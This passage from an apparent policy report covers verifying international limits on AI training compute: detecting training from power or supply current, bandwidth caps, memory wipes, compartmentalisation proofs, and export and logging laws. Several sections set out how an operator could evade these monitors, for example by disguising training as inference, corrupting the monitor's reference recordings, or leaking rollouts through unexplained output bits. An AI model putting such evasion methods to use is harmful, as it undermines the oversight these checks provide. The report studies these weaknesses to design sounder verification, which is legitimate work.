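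An agreement could instead slow progress by cutting research compute. The AI Futures Project expects a tenfold cut to slow progress sixfold. If that slowdown applied to the threefold annual rate, a cap would loosen by only about 1.7 times in three years. The cut would have to apply to researchers everywhere, including those at declared data centres.

The disagreement partly depends on whether researchers need large computers to discover better algorithms. In an online discussion of Plan A, one participant guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a small group with a few chips would contribute little. Another participant thought researchers would probably find a much more efficient method that could run on modest hardware. The historical average is not enough to tell which of them is right, because it does not show how progress would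 continue under a cap.

#### Lowering the cap

The parties could review the cap regularly and reduce it when algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel use broad tests of models' abilities to decide the size of each reduction. For example, if a model matched an earlier model's results with a quarter of the computation, the panel could divide the cap by four. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

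Under the MIRI draft, monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would provide evidence for these reviews. The technical body could test the resulting models to see how much ability developers were getting from the same amount of computation. The tests would miss any improvement that its discoverers kept secret. The technical body's director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

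Lowering the cap works only while inspectors can find clusters of the size it prohibits. Scher and colleagues warn that, if progress continued at the past rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

#### Restricting research

A cap on unattested compute would require restrictions on research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

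Even a partly successful ban would help. If it slowed improvement from a factor of 3 per year to 1.5, the total gain over three years would fall from a factor of 27 to 3.4. After those three years, the equivalent of a 16-chip cap would be about 5 chips instead of less than one.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the cap effective. Critics argue that limiting publication would also make it harder for the public to assess AI risks.

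Verification would rely more on monitoring people than on monitoring machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. A large secret project that hired from this group might attract attention. A few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and a cap on AI chips would not stop them.

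## Distinguishing training from inference

Most proposed rules restrict training and leave inference largely free, because AI companies earn their money from inference and their customers depend on it. If a verifier could reliably tell the two apart, it could let a data centre serve customers privately and step in only when the machines began to train. If it can't, an operator can report training as inference, as in the earlier example of the 15,000 chips.

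According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, checking only what fraction of a cluster's compute went to training would probably not prevent covert development, because a verifier can learn little from such coarse figures about what the prover did.

### Why the two are becoming more alike

In ordinary pre-training, thousands of chips exchange results and update the weights together every few seconds. A verifier can look for this regular cycle or for the heavy traffic between chips, since inference has no such cycle and needs much less traffic. Two newer training methods make these signs less reliable.

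The first is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training then strengthens whatever scored well. Generating the attempts, known as rollouts, is inference. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay posted on an online forum, Joshua Clymer writes that generating and scoring rollouts makes up most of the work. One set of machines can generate the rollouts and another can update the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with rollouts from untrusted computers around the world. Its developers checked the rollouts up to 100 times faster than the computers generated them, and rewarded only valid batches. A machine that generates rollouts behaves much like one that serves customers, except that it regularly receives new weights.

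The second is low-communication training, in which groups of machines each train their own copy of the model and only occasionally combine their results. Clymer cites Google research that made these exchanges about 2,000 times less frequent with little loss of quality. One forum writer cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained by about 20 groups of machines, which exchanged updates every 30 steps after compressing them 146-fold. A frontier data centre would need thousands of groups, and nobody has trained Covenant-72B conventionally for comparison.

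### Patterns in the power supply

Training makes a chip's power use rise and fall at a steady frequency. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that inference has no such frequency because the mix of requests changes at every step. In their simulation, inference caused larger power variations than training in the frequencies they examined, but training's pattern stood out about ten times more clearly. They built the inference half of the simulation themselves because the earlier work they drew on did not model inference.

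Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers in cooperative clouds identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on disguised training or published false-alarm rates for power-based detection.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two studies that have since tested classifiers on disguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a GPU's electric current with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chip's own readings. Against one disguise that the classifiers had not been trained on, detection fell to 48–88% in the first study and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate back to at least 98% by adding a second test.

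Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, doubt that classifiers would work against a state, which has the resources to run whatever code would disguise its chips' activity. A classifier is trained on data from the verifier's own chips, so it may work less well on the prover's, and its training covers only the disguises that the verifier thought of. Measuring power outside the chip prevents the owner from falsifying the readings, but the owner still controls the software that determines how much power the chip draws. One forum writer asked an AI system to train a small network so that its power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The network learned, though the outline was imperfect.

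Scher and Thiergart also describe an alternative in which the verifier records what the declared work looks like on the prover's own chips and later flags anything different. To hide training, the prover would then have to make it resemble that particular work, which is harder than just making it not look like training.

### The supply-current experiment

Kimpson tested this alternative in November 2026 on one NVIDIA H200 that Amodo hosted. The experiment had five steps:

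1. A sensor clamped around the GPU's power cable measured changes in the current about 200,000 times a second.
2. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training, running inference or doing non-AI calculations. The inference recordings covered both reading prompts and generating text. The training recordings included five kinds of disguise, such as alternating training with inference or running both at once.
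3. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its pattern.
4. A statistical model learned only from recordings of declared work, meaning idle time and inference. It gave each new window a score for how much it differed from them.
5. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were above it.

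The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, although it was built without any examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 of these as detected because an alarm was already on when they began. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

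The test-day result is the stronger evidence because the monitor worked on new recordings, whereas Kimpson measured the 99.9% figure on recordings used to develop the method. But the test day included only training that alternated with inference. Running both at once, the hardest disguise to detect, appeared only in the development recordings, where its lowest score was just above the threshold.

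The experiment was also very small, with one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters. Nobody adjusted the disguises to defeat this detector, and the experiment left out the disguise that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies.

An alarm means the GPU is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI calculations. The verifier therefore has to record every kind of work the operator declares. Kimpson did not test how much recording would be needed for a company that serves many models to customers with changing demands.

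### Errors in the reference recordings

The method depends on recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. The verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's chips, so the operator could interfere with them.

Leaving idle time out of the reference is an easy error to notice. When Kimpson did this, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A harder error to notice is including idle time in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to train the model. With this error, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. The monitor also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

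Training during the reference recording has the same effect. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows in the threshold recordings reduced detection of the hardest disguise to zero.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recording to make sure no training takes place. They should record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also occasionally run known training to check that the monitor reacts. This training has to resemble the disguises the verifier is worried about, because the monitor with the corrupted threshold missed disguised training while still flagging more than 99% of ordinary training.

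### False alarms across a data centre

One alarm in 8.8 hours seems tolerable for a single GPU. For 100,000 GPUs running all day, it would mean:

100,000 × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 270,000 alarms a day

One alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If alarms occur independently, a 90% confidence interval runs from about 14,000 to 1.3 million a day. The alarm also came while the GPU was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The GPU generated text for less than half an hour, during which the monitor raised no alarms. Kimpson can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate during text generation is below 6.3 an hour, which would allow up to 15 million alarms a day across 100,000 busy GPUs.

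Real violations would be hard to find among so many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the GPUs each did one episode of hidden training a day, and the monitor flagged every episode. With 270,000 false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 270 would be real. An inspector who investigated 100 alarms at random would have a 31% chance of finding any hidden training.

The verifier could reduce false alarms by looking for alarms that occur together. At the upper end of Kimpson's estimate, an idle GPU is in alarm 0.1% of the time, so about 100 of the 100,000 would be in alarm at any moment. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,200 GPUs and could keep most of them in alarm for weeks. If the verifier responded only when at least 1,000 GPUs were in alarm at once, it would catch this run and avoid nearly all the false alarms.

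That rule works only if false alarms on different GPUs are unrelated. A software update could change the power use of thousands of GPUs at once, and an experiment on one GPU cannot show how often this would happen. The rule would also miss training on fewer than 1,000 GPUs.

### Limits on traffic between racks

The verifier could require changes to the data centre that would slow training down, instead of trying to recognise it. These changes rely on training usually moving far more data between machines than inference does.

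A data centre usually connects its racks with two networks. A very fast one carries the updates that chips exchange during training, and a slower one carries customers' questions and answers. As part of Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes removing the fast network. This would not be enough by itself, because the slower one may still carry about a terabyte a second for each rack, by one forum writer's rough estimate. The writer therefore suggests a cap of 10 megabytes a second on each rack. At one byte per parameter, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters is a terabyte:

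10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Without the cap, the same update would take about a second.

Low-communication training would recover much of the lost speed. If the trillion-parameter model used the same compression as Covenant-72B, each update would shrink to about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. The racks would send one after every 30 steps, which take about five minutes to compute, so training would be roughly ten times slower than normal. This calculation is rough, because no one knows how well the method works at that scale.

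Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design with two further restrictions. First, the operator divides its machines into "pods" with only enough memory to run the largest permitted model. Training needs several times more memory than inference, so training a model ten times larger would take about 480 terabytes, while a pod's GPUs would have 13.5. Second, a router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to pass work to one another.

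Lucid estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. The estimate comes from an analysis that the company generated with an AI model, and it covers only the pre-training of models larger than today's. Nobody has built or attacked the system. The design offers weaker protection against smaller models and new training methods. The verifier never handles model weights or customers' data, which is the design's main advantage.

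The proposed caps differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

| Cap for each rack or pod | Source | Time to send a one-terabyte update |
|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | Forum estimate | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | Clymer | 116 days |

The right bandwidth limit depends on which services the parties want to keep. Clymer roughly estimates that Google's text services need only about 20 kilobytes a second per rack. Video and programs that watch a computer screen need far more, and Lucid allowed for services that process many images. Lucid's design would force developers to move web searches and code execution out of the pods.

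A cap on traffic cannot stop training that fits inside a single rack. At 40% utilisation, a rack of 100 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in three days. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for training at that level. Clymer points out that developers might still make rapid progress by training thousands of small models in parallel and sharing only the results.

### Memory wipes

A rack that trains slowly behind a cap still accumulates new weights. Periodically wiping its memory would erase them, and the operator would then reload an approved model through a faster channel.

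The verifier needs proof that the memory was wiped. In Amodo's method, the verifier gives the prover enough random numbers to fill the memory, then asks for them back. The prover can answer correctly only if it stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else. The verifier does not have to trust the prover's hardware, and Amodo wants the process to take minutes.

The first results are far from that. One forum writer reads Amodo's test as showing that a full wipe of a rack would take about 24 hours and leave more than 100 terabytes untouched, mostly in spare areas of the drives that the server cannot normally reach. That is enough for 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model. A rack wiped weekly would lose a seventh of its working time.

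Another participant suggested keeping storage drives out of the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of the rack's time. But Clymer thinks wipes would have to happen every few minutes to stop reinforcement learning, and clear more than 99.99% of the memory. By his figures, a small, 1-gigabyte model fits in 0.005% of the GPU memory in a rack of 100 chips.

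### Compartmentalisation

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose instead to test whether a workload is compartmentalised, meaning that it divides into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it, even with algorithms designed to pass the test.

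In a forum comment, a co-author explained the argument with an example. The prover first commits to a fixed model and its code. Anyone with these can reproduce an answer from the text the model read, which is about 2 megabytes for a million tokens. Reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much data and computation.

The prover might divide training into small steps, each with no more text than an ordinary question. But every step also depends on the current weights and other values left by the previous steps. For a very large model, these come to 10–20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the permitted input. They are not part of the fixed model, so they would count as input, and the step would fail the test.

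Compression could narrow these gaps, but it would have to narrow them by a factor of millions. The verifier could check the limits without seeing the model or the customers' text, which would avoid much of the dispute over secrets. The forum writer who estimated the bandwidth cap called the proposal promising but had not yet determined whether it would work.

### Would these limits slow reinforcement learning?

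Clymer argues that the prototypes available when he wrote would probably have little effect on reinforcement learning. The declared machines could generate rollouts, which is most of the work and looks like permitted inference, while a much smaller group of undeclared chips updated the weights. Some studies suggest that training on the most useful 5% of rollouts works about as well as training on all of them, so the undeclared chips would not need every rollout.

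The argument assumes that a developer could hide about 5% of its compute, which is plausible for a state. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's compute. If China held a tenth of the world's chips, that would be 1–14% of its own stock.

The developer would still have to send new weights to the declared machines and get the rollouts out. Recomputation makes the second task harder, because the rollouts would come from a changing model that the developer had not declared. Clymer thought a check with a 1% margin of error might still let enough of them through. He based his figures on about a week's research, so they are rough.

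He also names three measures, any one of which would probably make the approach impractical with current algorithms:

- Accounting for more than 95% of the declared machines' computation or memory, which would leave little for undeclared work.
- Wiping their memory every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes a second, even a 3-gigabyte model takes more than eight hours to load.
- Reducing the unexplained part of the outputs to below 0.01%.

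Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around these measures, or less if AI systems were doing the research. He first wrote that none of the measures was obviously feasible at short notice. He later added that the first and third probably are, and that he expected prototypes within months.

Counting FLOP is difficult in practice because a model generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so an honest operator's server typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. The count would leave the unused capacity unexplained unless the operator filled it with useless calculations. Accounting for memory may work better, but no one had demonstrated a robust version when Clymer wrote.

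Exact recomputation could provide the third, because, as Cankaya argues, the prover could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

If exact matching proves impractical, the verifier could instead measure how much information remains unexplained. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes this approach and requires the prover to show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. If the computation gave a token a probability of p, the unexplained information is −log2(p) bits, so a token predicted with certainty leaves 0 bits and one with a probability of one half leaves 1 bit.

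Even a small remainder can let out too much data. One forum writer tested proofs that use a whole-number version of the model and found that about 0.3 bits per token remained unexplained. At the 2,000 tokens a second per GPU assumed earlier, a rack of 100 GPUs could send out about 7.5 kilobytes of hidden data a second. Sending out a terabyte of weights at that rate would take four years. But the writer estimates that 0.3 bits is about a tenth of the information in a typical token, so as much as 10% of the rollouts might get out, which is 1,000 times Clymer's limit.

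Even exact recomputation shows only which model wrote a text, not how someone will use it. A developer could pass every check while an approved model solves millions of maths problems, then train another model on the solutions using chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

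## Domestic rules that could require attestation

A government does not need an agreement with a rival state to make companies on its own territory log their AI training. Neither the EU nor the United States requires such logs yet, but both already make companies report on their models, chips or customers, and a logging requirement could build on those duties.

### The EU's powers over model providers

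Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require anyone to train on attested hardware, so if the Commission asked for a training log today, it would receive a document that the company had written itself.

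Erben and colleagues divide verification into confirming the compute that providers declare and finding undeclared runs. They discuss comparing a provider's figures with one another, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues' advice on timing matters more for logging. They propose that a provider notify the Commission when it commits resources to a pre-training run. The Commission could then still collect hashes of the code, data and starting weights, which several of the designs described earlier need before training begins. A notice sent after the run crossed the threshold would be too late for this.

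Erben and colleagues also recommend using the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A logging duty limited to those models would affect only a few companies. It would still need a rule for when a log starts and ends, because developers now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

### Reports and audits in the United States

The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are one way to introduce logging. If the state added signed records from a developer's hardware to the list of required evidence, auditors could ask for them when they check the developer's compliance.

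At the federal level, the pending FRONTIER Act relies on reports from developers. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describe three duties in the version introduced in July 2026. As Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain, a developer would have to:

- publish a framework that covers how it reviews risks before using a model internally
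- send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that internal use
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours

A revised version may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. An auditor of such work would want to know how much computing a company used for AI research and how much for serving customers. The company's own summary cannot settle this, but an attestation log could help.

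### The Chip Security Act

The American rules closest to attestation apply to chips that leave the country. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop buyers from diverting exported AI chips to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent the act needed agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

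A detailed version of the text comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which one of the bill's sponsors offered to the House in June. The final wording may differ, but Eastland's sources say that the bill has changed very little. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad, so that it could reliably check whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The text accepts several kinds of mechanism, including:

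- on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved location
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American-headquartered company or another body that the Department considers reliable
- location checks that time messages between a chip and trusted servers

"Attestation" has its ordinary legal meaning here, in that the company makes the statement. The company must also certify that it has kept secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. It could meet both requirements without producing any of the cryptographic evidence described earlier.

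The mechanisms also reveal less than a training log would. A chip that never left its approved building would pass even if it had been used all year to train a prohibited model.

Two other provisions are more useful for a logging regime. The first would let the Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, much like the chip register described earlier. The second would require it to study stronger mechanisms, starting within two years of enactment, and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. The Department could then make those mechanisms compulsory. It could therefore require signed hardware reports without another vote in Congress, though only to enforce export controls.

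The text's largest gap is that it does not apply to chips inside the United States. American companies own about 80% of the world's stock of chips.

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

An export licence can carry conditions that would be harder to impose on a domestic company. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. President Trump said 25% would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

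Officials then argued with Nvidia over how much sellers should have to know about their buyers. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), relaying Semafor's reporting, says the draft conditions would have required sellers to identify their cloud customers before any shipment and screen buyers of more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia's general counsel called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and the company wanted vetting to start at tens of thousands of chips.

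An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, a buyer with 3,000 H200s would need about 2.6 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, while a buyer with 30,000 would need 96 days.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, citing licensing records released by a House committee chairman. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China. The administration could have asked buyers for workload records in exchange for the chips, but it loses that leverage when sales stop. Congress may also rule out a similar bargain over better chips. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure attached to the defence bill, would block sales of the next generation to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland.

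### Cloud companies as reporters

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. An interim Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, makes data centres and their suppliers responsible for identifying those customers.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

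1,000 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. In a year at 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The trigger is therefore just below the number of chips a customer would need to complete a training run covered by the EU's extra duties within a year.

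The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources or workloads. It does not appear to add up the capacity one customer rents from unconnected companies, so it would miss a customer who rents a large total from several of them, as in the earlier example of ten cloud companies.

Suppliers have to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Baker and colleagues proposed treating a state's refusal of inspectors in much the same way.

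The duty also continues after delivery, so a data centre that starts renting that much capacity to a restricted customer years later needs authorisation then. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

For five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), the rule also produces records similar to a delivery ledger. Shipments there need a licence unless the recipient is American-owned, in which case the parties must file monthly reports. These list the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, any other end users, the product, the quantity and the date. They would supply the "deliveries" in the stock calculation described earlier. But the reports need not include serial numbers, so an inspector could compare totals but not tell whether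 a particular chip was the one delivered.

None of these records shows what the chips computed. Erben and colleagues note that compute providers could verify how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's proprietary information. A cloud company could therefore report chip-hours alongside the customer's identity. To report whether those hours went to training, it would need one of the technical methods described in earlier sections.

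The rule may not last in its present form. The Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule appears to claim this power without the new law. If a court rejected that claim, requirements based on shipping chips would be legally safer than requirements based on renting them out. Nvidia says it supports legislation that would settle the question.

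### Nvidia's tool and the G42 pilot

Some companies have started to offer assurance beyond what the law requires. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software shows which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for use in Commerce Department audits. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

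The operator installs server software that sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the software also provides cryptographic attestation that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, send readings without this attestation.

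Nvidia's monitoring software collects more data than the audits need. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists power use, GPU utilisation, memory traffic and the performance of links between chips. Researchers use much the same signals to distinguish training from inference. A regulator could ask for summaries of these signals without waiting for new hardware. But the operator manages the software, so the readings would be weak evidence against an operator willing to falsify them.

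G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said in February 2026 that it intended to develop a voluntary "assurance framework" for the American-designed chips in its data centres. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* that Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, described it to Congress as a pilot for large companies. The framework would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users to assure American policymakers that nobody was misusing the clusters.

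As described, the framework would attest to where the chips are and who uses them. It would not show whether an approved user was training a model or running one. It was only a plan when G42 announced it, so it is not evidence that such tracking works.

Companies in the United Arab Emirates have a commercial reason to make such offers. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent there, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. A government that wanted training logs could make them a condition of such approval.

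### What a logging law would have to settle

Existing rules answer some of the questions that a law on training logs would face, but they answer them for a different purpose.

| Question | Existing or proposed rules | What a training-log law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The November rule counts the capacity available to a customer, and the AI Act counts FLOP | Both measures, since a company with a large cluster could do many small runs or one large one |
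| Trade secrets | The Chip Security Act text gives priority to confidentiality when the Department designs stronger mechanisms | A list of what the regulator receives, such as hashes and totals, and what stays in a closed facility |
| Exemptions | The Act's text exempts chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, and the November rule exempts capacity used only for certain commercial recommendation systems | A limit on the total exempt capacity, because all of it is unattested compute |
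| Penalties | The Act's text applies the penalties in existing export law | Separate penalties for a late log, a missing log and a false one |

The Act also lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily, provided it gives Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A similar waiver in a training-log law could undo the scheme, because the developers with the most chips would have the strongest competitiveness argument.

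#### Who signs and who reads

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows the risk of relying on a seller's own count. American authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed deployed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Bloomberg later reported, according to Freedom Bunker, that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips short. At the speed of an H100, that many chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days.

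A law could require each chip to sign the technical record of its own work, and a senior manager to sign a statement that the log covers all of the company's chips. The manager's statement would be needed because each chip's record covers only that chip, and because only a person or company can be prosecuted for lying. An outside auditor would then compare the statement with delivery records.

It also matters which agency reads the logs. Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce Department agents who were investigating Megaspeed, and the case moved to the Justice Department soon afterwards. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Whether or not pressure played a part in that case, a regulator that also promotes an industry's exports may come under pressure to overlook a gap. One safeguard would be to send the latest hash of each log to a second body, such as a court or a legislative auditor,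 so that nobody could alter earlier entries undetected, even with the first regulator's help.

#### When attestation fails

Hardware that nobody has tampered with will sometimes fail to produce a valid report. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department require notification when a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. A logging law could do the same and base the repair period on how much computing a company could do in that time.

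Suppose 1% of a 32,000-chip cluster stopped attesting and the law allowed 30 days for repairs. If all 320 chips were working together on something else at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. That is about 3% of the EU's threshold, so a regulator enforcing that threshold could accept 30 days. MIRI's draft treaty would require prior approval for a run of that size, so 30 days would be too long under the treaty. After the deadline, the chips could count towards the cap on unattested compute until the owner repaired them, switched them off or let an inspector examine them.

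### Objections and replies

#### Feasibility

According to the Semafor report, Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would require entirely new technology and that the checks would be easy to fool. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called the requirements of the Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could certainly meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

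Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking tool makes it hard to defend the claim that location tracking is impossible. The decision does not resolve the second complaint, that someone could fool the checks, and Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during an audit. It also provides little evidence about whether training logs are feasible, because their hardest parts are still research problems.

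#### Remote shut-off

Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers". This concern is serious because anyone who stole the means of control could disable chips at many companies at once.

The Chip Security Act addresses the kill-switch objection by stating that nothing in it directs the Department to require one. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable chips either. A training log would not need that power, because it only has to record and sign, but enforcement would then depend on courts and inspectors after the violation. Foster wants to go further and plans a bill that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. That requirement would resemble the renewable licences described earlier, and the kill-switch objection would apply to it in full.

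#### Cost

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argues that the chip bills could weaken American competitiveness, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

The only official cost estimate is low. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the government would need 10 more staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, and that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. The second figure covers companies that would have to supply information but do not need an export licence. It leaves out most of what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because the office does not count licence conditions as mandates. Infobae reports a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that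 timed location checks would be the cheapest of the options.

#### Surveillance

A government that held these logs would know which companies rented computing power, how much they used and when. That could reveal a start-up's new product before its launch. The techniques described earlier reduce this risk, because a regulator can check hashes and totals without seeing code or data. But they can't hide the customer's identity from a regulator that has to decide whether the customer is under foreign control. Foreign customers have another reason for concern, because the records would go to the American government. Huizenga's text directs the Department to explain how its rules would work in countries whose privacy laws restrict such transfers.

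#### Concentration of power

Attestation could also favour large companies. If a logging system cost $2 million to set up and chips cost $30,000 each, the system would add 0.2% to the hardware cost of a 32,000-chip cluster but 13% to that of a 500-chip one. A high threshold would exempt small firms but leave more compute unattested.

Approval lists create a different advantage. The November rule exempts American-owned recipients in the five listed countries from needing a licence, while their local competitors have to apply for one. Nvidia also has some power to favour particular companies. According to Tom's Hardware, cloud companies in Southeast Asia now have to join its tracking system to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. If passing a government audit also depended on the tracking data, Nvidia would control both the supply of chips and the evidence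 used in the audit. It would have less power if several accredited bodies could check the logs under published rules, with a right of appeal.

Fist and colleagues at IFP want AI policy to avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage or creating a regulatory system that others could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They are also unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the costs. Their recommendations on verification therefore aim to speed up the development of the technology, so that parties who distrust each other could use it in a future agreement. They support legal mandates to disclose information about risk management, but not the science behind AI progress.

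That is a strong argument against making companies use unproven methods such as recomputing training steps. It is weaker against requiring chip inventories and customer records, because the November rule already partly requires them and a later training log would need them anyway.

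## Agreement between rival states

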